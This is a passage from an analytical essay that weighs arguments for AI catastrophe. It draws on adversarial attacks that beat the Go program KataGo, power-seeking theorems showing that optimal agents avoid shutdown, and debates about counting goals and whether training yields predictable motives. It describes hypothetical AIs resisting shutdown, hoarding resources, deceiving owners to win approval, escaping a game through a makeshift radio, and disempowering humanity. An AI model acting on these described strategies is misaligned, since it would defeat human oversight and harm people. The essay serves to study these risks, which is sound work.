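A player that has beaten many ordinary opponents may also have a weakness that none of them looked for. The clearest case is from Go, a board game in which players place stones on a grid and capture groups of enemy stones by surrounding them. KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program, played far better than any human professional. Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained a second program purely to beat it.

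Go programs usually learn by playing against themselves. The attacker instead played against a frozen copy of KataGo and learned only from its own side of the games. When it looked ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. This is consistent with Vinge's Principle, because the predictions came from the superior agent's own network.

The first attacker got KataGo, playing without any look-ahead, to end the game too early. A simple rule against early passing stopped this, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against the protected version. The team then trained a new attacker against that version, and it found a different attack. It gets KataGo to build a large ring of stones and then captures the whole ring. Its training used about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo.

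The attacker won 97% of 1,000 games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which is enough to make KataGo much stronger than the best humans. The attacker still won 72% of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions, which takes more than an hour per move on a good home computer. In the games KataGo lost, its estimate of its own chance of winning typically stayed above 99% until shortly before the end, often until one move before the capture.

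The attacker beats KataGo but is otherwise a terrible Go player. It loses to human amateurs, who lose to KataGo. Ratings can't represent this cycle because they place all players in a single order. Someone who rated the attacker by its games against amateurs would have expected KataGo to win practically every time.

Kellin Pelrine, an expert Go player on the team, learned the trick from the attacker's games. Without computer help, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server. He even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start, enough for a human professional to beat practically anyone. KataGo had been public since 2019, and Wang and colleagues knew of nobody who had exploited the weakness before them.

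KataGo's developer responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of KataGo's training games from positions where the ring attack was under way. By the following May, the original attacker could hardly win a game. After more training, the attacker won 47% of 400 games against the new network, which again searched 4,096 positions per move.

Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence on later networks, along with two others:

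- **More training on prepared positions.** A new version of the ring attack beat KataGo's network of May 2024 in 56% of games, even with 65,536 positions per move. Another attacker had found an unrelated trick, in which KataGo gives away two stones for nothing, and won 91% of its games against the network of December 2023 at a low search setting.
- **Nine rounds of attack and defence.** The defender learned to beat every attacker it had already met. The last attacker still won 42% of games at 65,536 positions per move. A newly trained attacker, using less than 5% of the defender's computing power, won 81% at a lower setting.
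- **A different kind of neural network.** The team built a Go program of professional strength on a vision transformer, a design from image recognition, in place of KataGo's convolutional network. It also lost to ring attacks.

None of the three defences withstood a newly trained attacker. Humans find the variants of the ring attack similar and about equally easy to stop, but the defended programs had to learn to stop each one more or less separately.

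A superior agent can thus lose to an inferior one that has found its weak spot. To find KataGo's, the attackers practised against a copy that did not change, using more than 2,000 days of computing time on a single graphics processor. Someone who played KataGo in 2021 without such practice would have lost. The developers of an advanced AI also have copies to practise on, but this advantage would shrink if the system could change or behave differently under test. A superior agent could also look for weak spots in people, and nothing in the Go results suggests that people have fewer.

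A less dangerous weakness of Stockfish is that it can misjudge fortresses, positions where one side has more pieces but cannot break through. In the example from *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn’t need to be)*, White can move his rooks around forever while Black shuffles his king, and a person sees at once that the game is a draw. Stockfish evaluates the position as winning for White until its search gets close to the point where the game is drawn because 50 moves have passed without a capture or pawn move.

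A commenter on the essay explained that nobody has fixed this because changes to Stockfish are tested in games against its previous version, and fortresses are so rare that detecting them has not been worth the extra complexity. Fortresses do occur in serious play, however. *Season 27 superfinal games 91-100, season summary* (2025) describes one from a match between Stockfish and Leela, in a position that Stockfish for a while evaluated as winning for itself. Stockfish still won the match, with 35 wins, 18 losses and 47 draws.

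The essay concludes that an AI could defeat humanity while remaining worse than people at some things. That is a fair reading of Stockfish's record, because at worst its weakness usually turns a win into a draw, and few opponents can bring it about on purpose. Doing so is easier against Leela when it starts with fewer pieces. One amateur with an extra rook got draws by blocking the position and moving his king back and forth between two squares, in one game for about a hundred moves. He drew five of 14 games and lost the rest. Avoiding a loss is easier than winning, so a forecast depends on whether humanity's situation has an outcome equivalent to a draw.

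### Options that nobody has listed

Stockfish can only choose among the legal moves, because its program has no other options, such as upsetting the board or bribing the arbiter. There is no complete list of possible actions for an agent acting in the world.

Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* calls an agent cognitively uncontainable if people can't survey its possible strategies in advance. This is usually because the agent is more intelligent, but an agent that is less capable than people overall can also be uncontainable if it searches among strategies that people find hard to consider. KataGo's attacker seems to be an example, though the article doesn't discuss it. Human amateurs beat the attacker by playing normally, yet nobody had thought of its strategy.

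An agent is strongly uncontainable when it knows facts that people lack, so that they would not recognise its strategy as a good one even if they saw it beforehand. Similarly, a medieval person shown the blueprint for an air conditioner would not recognise it as a good way to cool a room.

Noughts and crosses is an exception here too, because people can consider every possible move. Arbital adds that this holds only as long as the program can't affect anything outside the game. In its deliberately silly example, a program switches its transistors so that they act as a radio, gets onto the internet and offers a bystander twenty thousand dollars to punch its opponent in the face. The point is that every game takes place on a physical object in a much more complicated world.

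If the agent has options that nobody has listed, blocking the listed ones doesn't show that humanity is safe. A forecaster can't assume that the unlisted options would work, either. The strategies that chess programs use have been tested in millions of games, but we can't know how often a strategy that no one has thought of would succeed.

### Does the comparison with games carry over to the world?

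In a conflict with an AI, people would start with nearly all the resources. They own the factories, power stations and weapons, and eight billion of them can act independently of the AI. The odds games show that such a material lead need not be decisive, but they don't measure how large this one is. Chess players can compare a knight with a rook because they have played thousands of games with each missing. Nobody knows how many rating points an army or an electricity grid is worth, or how many points stronger the AI would be.

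Time could matter as much as material. People resemble Benjamin with his hour if they can take months to check what the machine is doing, and Caruana if the important decisions take seconds. Humans who beat Leela in Jerusalem usually did it by simplifying the position while they were still well ahead. People could similarly restrict or switch off a system early, provided they noticed the danger and agreed on what to do.

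Another objection is that in a chaotic system, small errors in knowledge of the present grow exponentially, so even a vastly better forecaster can see only a little further. Suppose every error doubles each day. Someone who knows today's state to one part in a thousand can forecast for about ten days, because ten doublings multiply the error by 1,024. A rival who measures a million times more precisely gains only about twenty more days. Extra thinking doesn't help him, because the limit comes from what he can measure.

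Chess has no such limit, because both players see the exact position, so an engine that calculates more can keep looking further ahead. Weather is chaotic, and wars, markets and elections may be partly chaotic too, although nobody knows how quickly errors grow in them. In the ten-move model, chaos would reduce the correlation between a player's estimates and the true values of the moves, which would lower the chance of winning, at least when the moves' benefits come much later.

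An agent that can keep correcting its course needs much less foresight. The driver going to the airport doesn't have to predict every traffic light, because she can react to each one as she reaches it. In the example with doubling errors, an agent that measures and adjusts the system every day has to predict only one day ahead. Chaos is therefore a serious obstacle to a plan that has to run for months without correction, or one where the first visible failure would alert everyone. It is a smaller obstacle to an agent that gains influence gradually and can recover from its mistakes.

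Having more options also tends to favour the better searcher. Suppose each turn in the ten-move model offered a thousand moves instead. The best of a thousand draws averages about 3.24, compared with 1.54 for the best of ten, while a random choice still averages 0. For a player with a correlation of only 0.1, the chance of reaching the target after 40 turns rises from 27% to about 68%.

This assumes that the player judges the new moves as well as the old ones. If most of the thousand moves are unfamiliar and the correlation falls to 0.05, the chance is only about 29%, and nearly all the benefit is gone. Openness therefore helps a superior agent a great deal only if its judgement extends to the unfamiliar options. The opponent may also have gained new options.

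A small advantage adds up over many turns, so the agent also doesn't need a brilliant plan. The Jerusalem games are an example. Leela Chess Zero reports that the machine gradually reduced its disadvantage until one serious human error made the game close, then usually won through further small errors. Nobody beat it at rook odds with an accuracy below 97% on Lichess's measure, and some people lost with 92%. In the challenge where Leela gave up its queen for a knight, Leela Chess Zero reports that the people who won needed more than 70 moves on average.

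Small advantages add up only while the contest continues and the weaker side can't protect a lead. In that challenge, many titled players tried for a prize that required a positive score over 30 games. Only Jeffery Xiong, one of the best blitz players in the world, won it, with 20 points to 14. An observer who knew only that Leela was the stronger player would have wrongly predicted that he would lose.

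### Conditions for an extreme probability

Superiority alone supports a probability close to 1 when all of the following hold:

1. The superior agent is far enough ahead to outweigh whatever the other side starts with, at the speed at which the contest will take place.
2. The other side has no weakness to exploit that would cancel this advantage, and no easy way to force a draw. Evidence for this has to include opponents who searched for such a weakness, because a record against ordinary opponents can miss it.
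3. The agent's better judgement covers the options that will decide the contest, including any that nobody has listed.
4. The contest lasts long enough for small advantages to add up, and the agent can see the results of its actions in time to correct them.

An ordinary game between Stockfish and a human who has not prepared a special trick meets all four conditions, and enough games have been played to check this. Each condition might also hold in a conflict between people and a much more capable AI, but we have no comparable record to show that it would. A large enough advantage could satisfy the first condition whatever people start with, except in a case like that of the lone king, but we would also have to forecast how large the advantage would be.

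Doubt about whether the four conditions hold limits the overall probability that the superior agent wins, even if it would almost certainly win when they do. Suppose a forecaster gives the agent a 99% chance of winning if all four hold and a 50% chance otherwise. If she is 90% sure that they hold, the overall probability is 0.9 × 0.99 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 94%. If she is only 60% sure, it is about 79%. Raising the 99% to 100% would add less than one percentage point in either case, so she would learn more by examining the conditions than by imagining a stronger opponent.

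## What can be predicted when the agent's goal is unknown?

The four conditions for an extreme probability all concern whether a superior agent gets its way. Knowing that it will is enough to predict a chess result, because everyone knows both players want to win. Yudkowsky wrote in 2008 that he could predict the outcome of Kasparov's game because he knew Kasparov's goal. But a grandmaster who has secretly taken a bribe to lose will get his way by losing, and anyone who bet on him to win will lose money.

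Nobody knows a future AI's goals in this way, and Yudkowsky and Soares don't claim to. In their 2025 book, they call the preferences of a mature AI "complicated, practically impossible to predict, and vanishingly unlikely to be aligned with our own". Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu criticize this sentence in particular in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (2025).

The chess argument therefore shows only that a sufficiently superior agent will probably get what it wants. To conclude that catastrophe is likely, we also need the premise that its success would be bad for us. The goal itself might exclude us, or the agent might have to remove us or take control from us to achieve it.

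This premise doesn't have to specify the goal. If the visitor on his way to the airport gets into the wrong car and doesn't know where the driver is going, he can still predict that the car will leave the street, because nearly every destination is somewhere else. If the tank is almost empty, he can also predict that the driver will stop for fuel, because nearly every journey needs it.

Writers on AI use both kinds of reasoning. Instrumental convergence, the claim that agents with very different final goals would seek many of the same means, resembles the prediction about fuel. The counting argument, that most possible goals leave no room for humans, resembles the prediction about leaving the street.

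### Means that many goals share

The computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that advanced AI systems of any design would by default have reasons to acquire computing power and other resources. According to Benson-Tilsen and Soares in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, he therefore worried that even an AI with a harmless goal could do great harm as a side effect of pursuing it.

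The philosopher Nick Bostrom lists five such means: staying in existence, keeping one's present goals, thinking better, developing technology and acquiring resources. He combines the list with the orthogonality thesis, that high intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* discusses Bostrom's example of an AI that wants only to calculate the digits of π. More hardware would let it calculate more digits. People might switch it off, and their bodies are made of matter it could use, so it would have reasons to get rid of them even though its goal has nothing to do with them.

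Arbital gives the example of a giant alien machine whose purpose nobody knows. We might still recognise its superconducting cables as an efficient way to move electrical power, and conclude that an intelligent designer had built the machine for some purpose.

That example differs from a forecast because we recognise the cables after somebody has laid them. A forecaster has to say in advance that an AI will gather energy, and on a scale that leaves too little for us. A wristwatch and a steelworks both need energy, but we can't infer from this how much either will use.

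Gallow, a philosopher, also distinguishes between what would be useful to have and what is rational to pursue. A billion pounds would help most people achieve their aims, yet few try to become billionaires, because the attempt would take up their lives and probably fail. Similarly, an AI whose only goal is to bring you a pint of milk as soon as possible has no reason to build a power station first, because that would delay the milk.

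Some people have replied to Gallow that acquiring resources would have much smaller downsides for a superintelligence. He answers that a downside is something the agent doesn't want, so a claim about downsides is implicitly a claim about the agent's goals. But at least one downside, the risk of failure, counts against an attempt under almost any goal, and that risk falls as the agent becomes more capable.

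### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) gave the argument a mathematical form in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They model the world as a Markov decision process, a set of states with actions that lead from one state to another. A reward function gives each state a number, which the agent collects whenever it visits that state. A reward t steps away is multiplied by γ^t, where the discount rate γ is between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. An optimal policy is a rule for choosing actions that maximizes the total discounted reward.

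In the paper's main example, the agent starts at a fork with three exits. It can shut down permanently, enter a room on the left with one state where it can stay put, or enter a room on the right with two such states. It can't come back from either room.

They define the power of a state s as

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × the average of [V*(s) − R(s)],

where V*(s) is the total that an optimal policy collects from s onwards, R(s) is the reward for s itself, and the average is over the reward functions that the agent might have. They subtract R(s) because the agent is already in s and has no control over that reward. The factor at the front converts the remaining total into an average per step.

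Suppose every state's reward is an independent random number between 0 and 1. The shutdown state then has a power of ½, the average of one such number. A state where the agent can stay in the right-hand room has a power of ⅔, because the agent can choose the better of two places to stay and the higher of two such numbers averages ⅔.

The theorems don't depend on that choice of random numbers. They start from any beliefs about the agent's rewards and shuffle the rewards among the states in every possible way. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, states the two main results in simplified form:

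- **Options give power.** Suppose one state offers a copy of all the paths that another offers, apart from the names of the states along the way. Then at least as many shuffles give the first state more power as give the second state more.
- **Optimal agents tend to keep options open.** Suppose two actions lead to separate regions, and the larger region contains a copy of the smaller. Then entering the larger region is optimal at least as often, across the shuffles, as entering the smaller.

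In the example, going right therefore does at least as well as going left, and going left does at least as well as shutting down. In *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (2022), Turner and Prasad Tadepalli show that in a small environment of this kind, an agent that maximises its long-run average reward does best to avoid shutdown under at least three-quarters of the shuffles. The agent in the example can stay for good in any of four states, including shutdown, so if their rewards all differ, shutdown gets the highest in only one shuffle out of four. In a richer environment, the share that favours shutdown can be far smaller. Turner and Tadepalli suggest that perhaps only one reward function in a million would make it best for Pac-Man to die at once.

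These results apply to optimal agents in a world with a known set of states. Turner and colleagues expected later work to extend them to agents produced by real training. They also conjectured, but did not prove, that far-sighted optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at other agents' expense. Nearly all of the danger comes from this conjectured behavior, because an AI can avoid being switched off without taking over the world.

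Thorstad, also a philosopher, adds that power in the theorems means only being well placed to achieve one's goals, whatever they are. An agent that wants to save the whales will seek power in this sense too. The results might explain why an AI that already intended to disempower humanity would resist being switched off, but they don't show that an AI would form that intention.

### Choices by an agent with random goals

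Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, and assumes for the sake of argument that her desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. He then asks which choices would be rational given those desires.

If Sia has two options, she is equally likely to prefer either. With three or more, she is somewhat more likely to choose an option that leaves less to chance. To see why, suppose that the value she puts on each possible world is an independent draw from the same normal distribution, with standard deviation σ. We don't know these values, so our estimate of how much she values an option has a standard deviation of

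σ × √(p₁² + p₂² + p₃² + …),

where the p's are the probabilities that the option gives to each world. An option that leads to one world for certain has a standard deviation of σ. If it spreads its probability evenly over four worlds, the standard deviation is only σ/2, because good and bad worlds partly cancel out. The certain option is therefore more likely to be her favourite, and also more likely to be the one she likes least. If Sia has one certain option and two that each spread over four other worlds, she chooses the certain one about 40% of the time and each of the others about 30%.

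Gallow finds that an agent with random desires has two further biases, towards keeping its present desires and towards having more choices later on. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, whose authors include Helena Ward and Jen Semler, disputes the first bias, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals. Gallow finds no bias towards survival, resources or self-improvement, and concludes that random desires give at best weak support to the claim that superintelligence would end in catastrophe by default.

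One reason his results are weaker than those of Turner and colleagues is that his agent, Sia, can care about what she does as well as where it leads. She might dislike interrupting her calculation of π to seize a power station, even if seizing it would let her calculate more digits later. In the model of Turner and colleagues, the agent cares only about the states it visits. Which model fits better depends on whether developers produce AIs that care only about results, and we can't learn that from either set of theorems.

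Tarsney (2025) is more favourable to instrumental convergence in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*. He measures an agent's power by the range of lotteries it can bring about, where a lottery assigns a probability to each possible outcome. If one position allows every lottery that another does and some more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the first. If the first position extends the range in every direction, the agent will practically always choose it, provided it isn't indifferent between all outcomes. Survival usually fits this description, because an agent that survives can normally get the same result as a destroyed one by doing nothing, and can also do other things.

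Most real choices, however, give up some options in exchange for others. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can then predict what an agent with random goals would choose. His proof uses an example that is easy to follow with ten possible outcomes. The agent has to choose between two positions:

- In the veto position, it rules out one outcome, and the other nine become equally likely.
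- In the boost position, it gives one outcome a probability of 3/12, and each of the others has 1/12.

An agent that is easy to please values nine of the outcomes at 1 and the tenth at 0. It prefers the veto, which is worth 1 to it, to the boost, which is worth 11/12. An agent that is hard to please values one outcome at 1 and the other nine at 0. It prefers the boost, worth 1/4, to the veto, worth 1/9. We can't say which position a random agent is more likely to choose unless we know how common each type is.

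This difficulty matters less if the agent can get close to absolute power, the ability to bring about any outcome with certainty. An agent with that power doesn't have to choose between vetoing outcomes and boosting them. Tarsney concludes that absolute power would tempt most agents unless they had to give up a great deal to get it or their prospects without it were already very good. In a world where even the strongest agents have rivals, we might be able to predict little from instrumental convergence. The second premise therefore depends partly on capability, because the further ahead an AI is, the more reason it has to seek such power.

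Even then, one agent can gain power without another losing it. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are all so accommodating that the group would accept anyone's suggestion, so each of them has absolute power over the toppings. One agent's power comes at another's expense only when they want different things and won't give way.

### How much power would it want?

Thorstad distinguishes the claim that AIs would seek some power from the claim that they would seek enough to disempower humanity permanently. The argument for catastrophe depends on the second claim. In Thorstad's comparison, almost everyone pursues money, but few people would rob a bank for it, even if they could get away with it. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne similarly point out that nation-states seek power but don't necessarily destroy all their competitors, perhaps because they care at least a little about the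 people in other states.

An AI might spare us even if it cared about us very little. The Earth intercepts less than a billionth of the Sun's light, so an AI that could collect the rest would give up almost nothing by leaving us ours. If sunlight were all that mattered, it would spare us if it valued our survival at even a billionth of everything else it wanted. But an AI with no concern for us would take our sunlight too, and one with very little concern might still remove us if it feared that we would build a rival.

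An AI that spared us might still keep control for itself, which would also be a catastrophe in the sense used here. Slight concern for our welfare makes extinction less likely, but it does much less to raise our chance of staying in charge.

### Counting the possible goals

The counting argument is that so few possible goals would be good for us that an AI is unlikely to have one of them. It doesn't depend on the AI seeking power over us as a means. Gallow quotes an early version in which Yudkowsky pictures a map of all possible minds, with all of humanity inside one tiny circle. In the online supplement to their book, Yudkowsky and Soares write that many different goals could make an AI play a friendly character, and that most of these would lead to results we couldn't survive if the AI pursued them hard.

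To get from "most possible goals" to "probably", the argument needs a rule for assigning a probability to each goal. The traditional rule is the principle of indifference, which gives equal probability to possibilities that we have no reason to tell apart. It works well for a fair die, but for goals, the probabilities it gives depend on how we divide the goals up.

Take an AI that someone has trained to paint a barn red. The book's supplement suggests that it might end up liking smooth arm movements, approving looks or bright colours. Suppose, for simplicity, that it has one overriding goal and that we are safe only if this is to do what its owner really wants. Here are four ways to list the possibilities, all of them invented:

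| List of possible goals | Number of goals | Share that are unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| The owner's wishes; something else | 2 | 50% |
| The owner's wishes; smooth movements; approving looks; bright colours | 4 | 75% |
| The same, with "bright colours" split into 100 shades | 103 | 99% |
| The same four, with "the owner's wishes" split into 100 versions | 103 | 3% |

The probability of danger rises from 50% to 99% and then falls to 3%, even though we know no more about the AI in the last row than in the first.

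The power-seeking theorems have the same weakness, because they count states. Thorstad shows this by replacing the shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large set of linked states that the agent can never leave and where it does only harmless things, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland has 100 states and the agent can stay in any of them, the best place to stay is in Dreamland for about 97% of the shuffles. The theorem then implies that most agents would go there and leave us alone.

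If we accept this result, we could make AIs safe by telling them about Dreamland. If we reply that any sensible agent would see the dreams as much the same, we are making assumptions about what agents care about instead of only counting states. The fact that shutdown is a single state then no longer shows that agents will avoid it.

Counting possibilities works for a melting ice cube and for a lottery because we have independent reasons for how we weight them. We know from physics how to weight the arrangements of molecules, and experiments confirm the predictions. The lottery's operators build and test the machine so that every ball is equally likely to come out. Training determines an AI's goals as the machine determines the winning balls, so we have to ask which goals training tends to produce.

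Defenders of the counting argument can best reply that the goals we would want are so specific that they make up a small share of possible goals under any reasonable way of counting. One such way gives more weight to goals with short descriptions. The goal of making as many paperclips as possible fits into one line, whereas philosophers have written at length about what is good for people without agreeing. However, "do what these people would want" is also short, and an AI that already understands people in detail would need little more to represent that goal.

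### Does training pick goals at random?

Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope objected to counting arguments in 2024, arguing that training does not sample goals evenly. Ordinary machine learning shows why this matters. Suppose a network has learned from a set of examples, and we test it on ten new yes-or-no questions. All 1,024 possible sets of answers are consistent with the examples, but only one is entirely right. If training picked a set at random, the network would almost never get all ten right. Well-trained networks often do, because training strongly favours some sets of answers over others.

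Thorstad makes the same objection about people, using himself as an example. He would help an old lady across the street rather than rob her. He could also blackmail or murder her, so most ways of shuffling the values he puts on these acts would make him a criminal. But his values came from his upbringing and his ability to learn, not from shuffling, so it doesn't follow that he was lucky to turn out decent, or that he would become more dangerous if somebody added more crimes to the list.

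One reply to the example with ten questions is that it should count the possible settings of a network's internal numbers, which are what training adjusts. Simple patterns may correspond to far more settings than complicated ones do, so counting settings could correctly predict that networks do well on new questions. One could then ask what share of the settings that pass training also give a network goals that are safe for us. Nobody has been able to carry out that count, so this reply shows only that a better counting argument is possible.

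Another reply, which doesn't rely on equal probabilities, is that training can't distinguish between goals that produce the same behaviour during training. Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes this point with the barn example. An AI that wants approving looks and one that wants what its owner wants both paint the barn red, so both get the reward. They behave differently only later, for example once deceiving the owner becomes a way to get approving looks.

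Barnett and colleagues object that we could say this about anyone. A coworker who brings home-made biscuits to the office might be generous or might be planning to poison everyone, and one could claim that most possible goals involving biscuits are not generous. Without specific evidence of a plot, we rightly ignore the possibility.

The example shows that a list of possible motives proves nothing by itself. But we trust the colleague partly because we know a lot about people, including that very few of them poison their colleagues. We have no comparable record for AIs that could take control. Without one, we should be less sure that their motives are harmless, though this doesn't mean we should be sure they are harmful.

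### Evolution and gradient descent

Yudkowsky and Soares use an analogy to evolution to support their claim that an AI's goals are unpredictable. Natural selection favoured people who had surviving descendants, but it did so by giving us a taste for sugar and fat and a desire for sex. That taste now leads us to eat ice cream, and we have sex using contraception. Somebody who knew only what evolution selected for could hardly have predicted either behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares expect a similar gap between what developers train an AI to do and the goals it ends up with.

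Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, the founders of the AI company Mechanize, think evolution is the wrong comparison for AI training. Developers train neural networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly calculates how a small change to each of the network's internal numbers would affect its errors, then adjusts all the numbers to reduce those errors. Evolution can change only the genome, which holds very little information compared with the brain and nothing that a person learns during life, so it is like training a program that then trains the network. Gradient descent adjusts the network itself, and they think it resembles the way a brain learns in this respect.

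They conclude that training makes motives predictable. They give the example of a child raised in a culture where everyone thinks lending money at interest is immoral, who will almost certainly come to think so too.

Historically, the conduct of such people seems harder to predict than their opinions. Medieval merchants grew up with a ban on charging interest, but many charged it anyway by hiding it in the exchange rates they used for foreign currency. The ban affected what they did, but anyone who predicted from it that they would lend for free would have been wrong.

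Harms defends the analogy against a similar critic, a philosophy blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog. The blogger argued that evolution never selected for organisms that cared about fitness as such, and that human trainers, unlike evolution, can plan ahead and train an AI in many different environments. Harms accepts that foresight is an important advantage, but doubts that it will be enough, for three reasons:

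- **Training rewards behaviour.** Like evolution, it affects what an agent cares about only indirectly. Politeness, ending with a question and telling people what they want to hear can all earn a reward, and an AI may come to value any of them for its own sake.
- **Trainers can't include technology that doesn't exist yet.** Evolution couldn't prepare our ancestors for condoms. Harms imagines a digital copy of a person who has altered himself to want nothing except to do accountancy. He thinks that practically none of an AI's training has any bearing on how to treat such a being.
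- **Dangerous lessons can generalise too.** An AI that runs out of time or computing power during training usually does worse and gets less reward. If good manners can carry over to new situations, so can a desire for resources.

These replies don't refute the claim that gradient descent exerts much finer control than evolution. But fine control helps only if the developers' measure of error captures what they want. If two sets of motives lead to the same answers on every training example, the measure can't favour the better one, however many numbers gradient descent adjusts. Gradient descent may still favour one of them for another reason, such as simplicity, but nobody yet knows whether that would be the one we want.

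Kraus (2025), reviewing the book for Lawfare in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, points out that engineers can pause AI training, look at the results, think up clever tests and change course, which no one could do with evolution. This difference doesn't depend on the details of gradient descent. It makes a repeated, visible mismatch less likely to survive in an AI than in an animal, but it helps less with a mismatch that appears only once the AI has more power than it had in any test.

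Predictable motives can also be bad. Harms notes that if slave owners had trained an AI by rewarding the answers they liked, it would have learned to defend slavery. Anyone could have predicted its answers, which would have been bad for most of the people affected. One reader of the essay by Barnett and colleagues doubted that an AI needs alien goals to be dangerous, since a human who became superintelligent might also cause a disaster by pursuing ordinary selfish goals.

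### How much of the probability depends on the goal?

Harms reports published figures from Bentham's Bulldog that separate goals from capability. They start with a 90% chance that somebody eventually builds AI that could decide to seize power. If so, there is a 30% chance that ordinary training fails to make it safe, and then a 30% chance that better methods fail too. If both fail, there is a 40% chance that people fail to notice the danger and shut the AI down in time, and then an 80% chance that the AI can defeat humanity. Multiplying the five figures gives 2.6%.

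The chess argument concerns the last figure, and the second premise concerns the two 30% figures. We can see how much each contributes by replacing it with certainty:

| Assumption | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|
| The blogger's own figures | 2.6% |
| The AI is certain to be able to defeat humanity | 3.2% |
| The AI is certain to have dangerous goals | 29% |
| Both are certain | 36% |

The blogger's total would rise elevenfold if he became convinced that a superintelligence's goals would be dangerous, but would barely change if he became convinced that it would always win.

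The result also depends on how the blogger estimates the chance of dangerous goals. Harms objects that many of the "better methods" had already failed at the previous step, so the blogger has counted some of his reasons for optimism twice. If the two steps overlapped completely and he counted them once, the chance of dangerous goals would be 30% instead of 9%, and the total would be 8.6%.

Other forecasters could divide the risk differently, and the two parts aren't fully independent, since Tarsney's result suggests that a more capable AI has more reason to seek control. But a forecaster who uses the argument from a superior agent can't be more confident of catastrophe than she is that the AI's goals would be dangerous. To reach 95% with this argument, she must be at least 95% sure about the goals, and a record of chess games can't justify that confidence.

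## Does not knowing what will happen make catastrophe unlikely, likely or unquantifiable?

Nobody knows what a future AI will want or how large its advantage over people will be. The economist Tyler Cowen thinks that when we know this little, we should treat catastrophe as a remote possibility. Roman Yampolskiy, who also stresses how little we can foresee, thinks catastrophe is almost certain. Others say we know too little to give it any probability.

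### Cowen's case that catastrophe is remote

Cowen (2023), in *There Is No Turning Back on AI*, expects the effects of AI to be as hard to foresee as those of earlier technologies. Nobody at the beginning of printing had any real idea of the changes it would bring, which he says included the scientific revolution and, more indirectly, the Wars of Religion. People at the beginning of the fossil fuel era had no better idea of what would follow. He therefore recommends "radical agnosticism", by which he means treating every specific scenario as pretty unlikely. Extinction is one such scenario, so he calls it a distant possibility, like every other future we might imagine.

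He also explains why intelligent people talk themselves into expecting the worst. Destroying things is easier than creating them, and also easier to describe. Anyone can describe the end of the world in one sentence, but nobody can describe how millions of firms, laws and habits will adjust to a new technology and still work together. People who think about the future from scratch therefore become more pessimistic the longer they do it.

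This is the best part of Cowen's case, because it gives a reason to discount the stories without claiming to know anything about AI. Suppose, using invented figures, that someone gives catastrophe a 10% probability, then spends a month looking for a convincing story of how it would happen. If she would find one 90% of the time when AI is dangerous and 20% of the time when it is safe, finding one should raise her probability to about 33%. But if such stories are so easy to invent that she would find one 80% of the time even when AI is safe, it should rise only to about 11%.

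The discount doesn't show whether she was right to start at 10%. Cowen also says that most of us are psychologically unable to imagine living through radical change, which would bias people the other way, towards expecting life to go on much as before.

Catastrophe can be likely even if every specific scenario is unlikely, because it is a broad class of end states. In the same way, "Black wins" can be nearly certain even though every final position is unlikely. A future in which humanity stays in control is also a broad class, so we can't infer which of the two is more probable from how unlikely each scenario is.

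### Alexander's reply

Cowen first published his essay on the blog Marginal Revolution (MR). Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, answered it in Astral Codex Ten's *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*. The fallacy is to conclude that a situation will be fine because it is completely uncertain. Alexander thinks people made the same mistake for years about when advanced AI would arrive, taking "we have no idea when" to mean "not soon".

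He asks us to imagine that astronomers spot a hundred-mile-long alien starship heading for Earth. We would have no idea what would happen, but we would hardly conclude that there was nothing to worry about.

Cowen might have been relying on a base rate, the frequency of similar events in the past. There have been perhaps a hundred major inventions since the beginning of agriculture, and none of them killed everyone, so the chance that the next one will seems close to 0%. Alexander instead counts about a dozen times when one human-like species gave rise to a more intelligent one, and each time the new species wiped out the old. That suggests a chance close to 100%. Anyone who prefers the first figure has to argue that AI is more like a new invention than a new species, and Alexander points out that Cowen hadn't done so.

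The small number of cases doesn't explain the gap between the two figures. Laplace's rule of succession, which allows for small samples, still gives (0 + 1)/(100 + 2), or about 1%, for inventions and (12 + 1)/(12 + 2), or about 93%, for successor species.

Both counts are also weak evidence. If an invention had killed everyone, nobody would be left to count it, so people will always count zero extinctions, however dangerous inventions have been. Fossils show that the older species disappeared but rarely show why, and *Homo habilis* and *Homo erectus* seem to have lived in the same part of Africa for several hundred thousand years. Alexander claims only that choosing a base rate is as hard as answering the original question, not that 100% is right.

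*Red teaming existential risk from AI* makes a more extreme version of the argument from inventions. It notes that the base rate of human extinction is zero and infers that any estimate should start from zero. But by Bayes' rule, no evidence can raise a credence that starts at exactly zero. Someone who followed this advice literally would still be certain that humanity would survive even after seeing the starship open fire.

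Cowen might instead have meant that extinction is only one of many possible futures, perhaps a hundred. But counting futures doesn't give the probability of extinction, because they are not equally likely or equally specific. Alexander applies the argument to the starship, whose aliens might want to share their technology, study us, buy uranium, convert us to their religion or settle on Venus, or might have died long ago. If killing everyone were one item in a list of a hundred and every item counted equally, its probability would be 1%, and adding items could lower it below 0.5%. But "The aliens want to study us" covers far more possibilities than "the aliens' religion requires them to give us gingerbread every 555 galactic years".

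Finally, Cowen might have thought that we should give no weight to a danger until somebody proves it is real. Alexander compares this to the early days of the coronavirus pandemic, when doctors said there was no evidence that the virus could spread between people. Nobody had studied the question yet, so there was also no evidence that it couldn't.

### Cowen's answers since then

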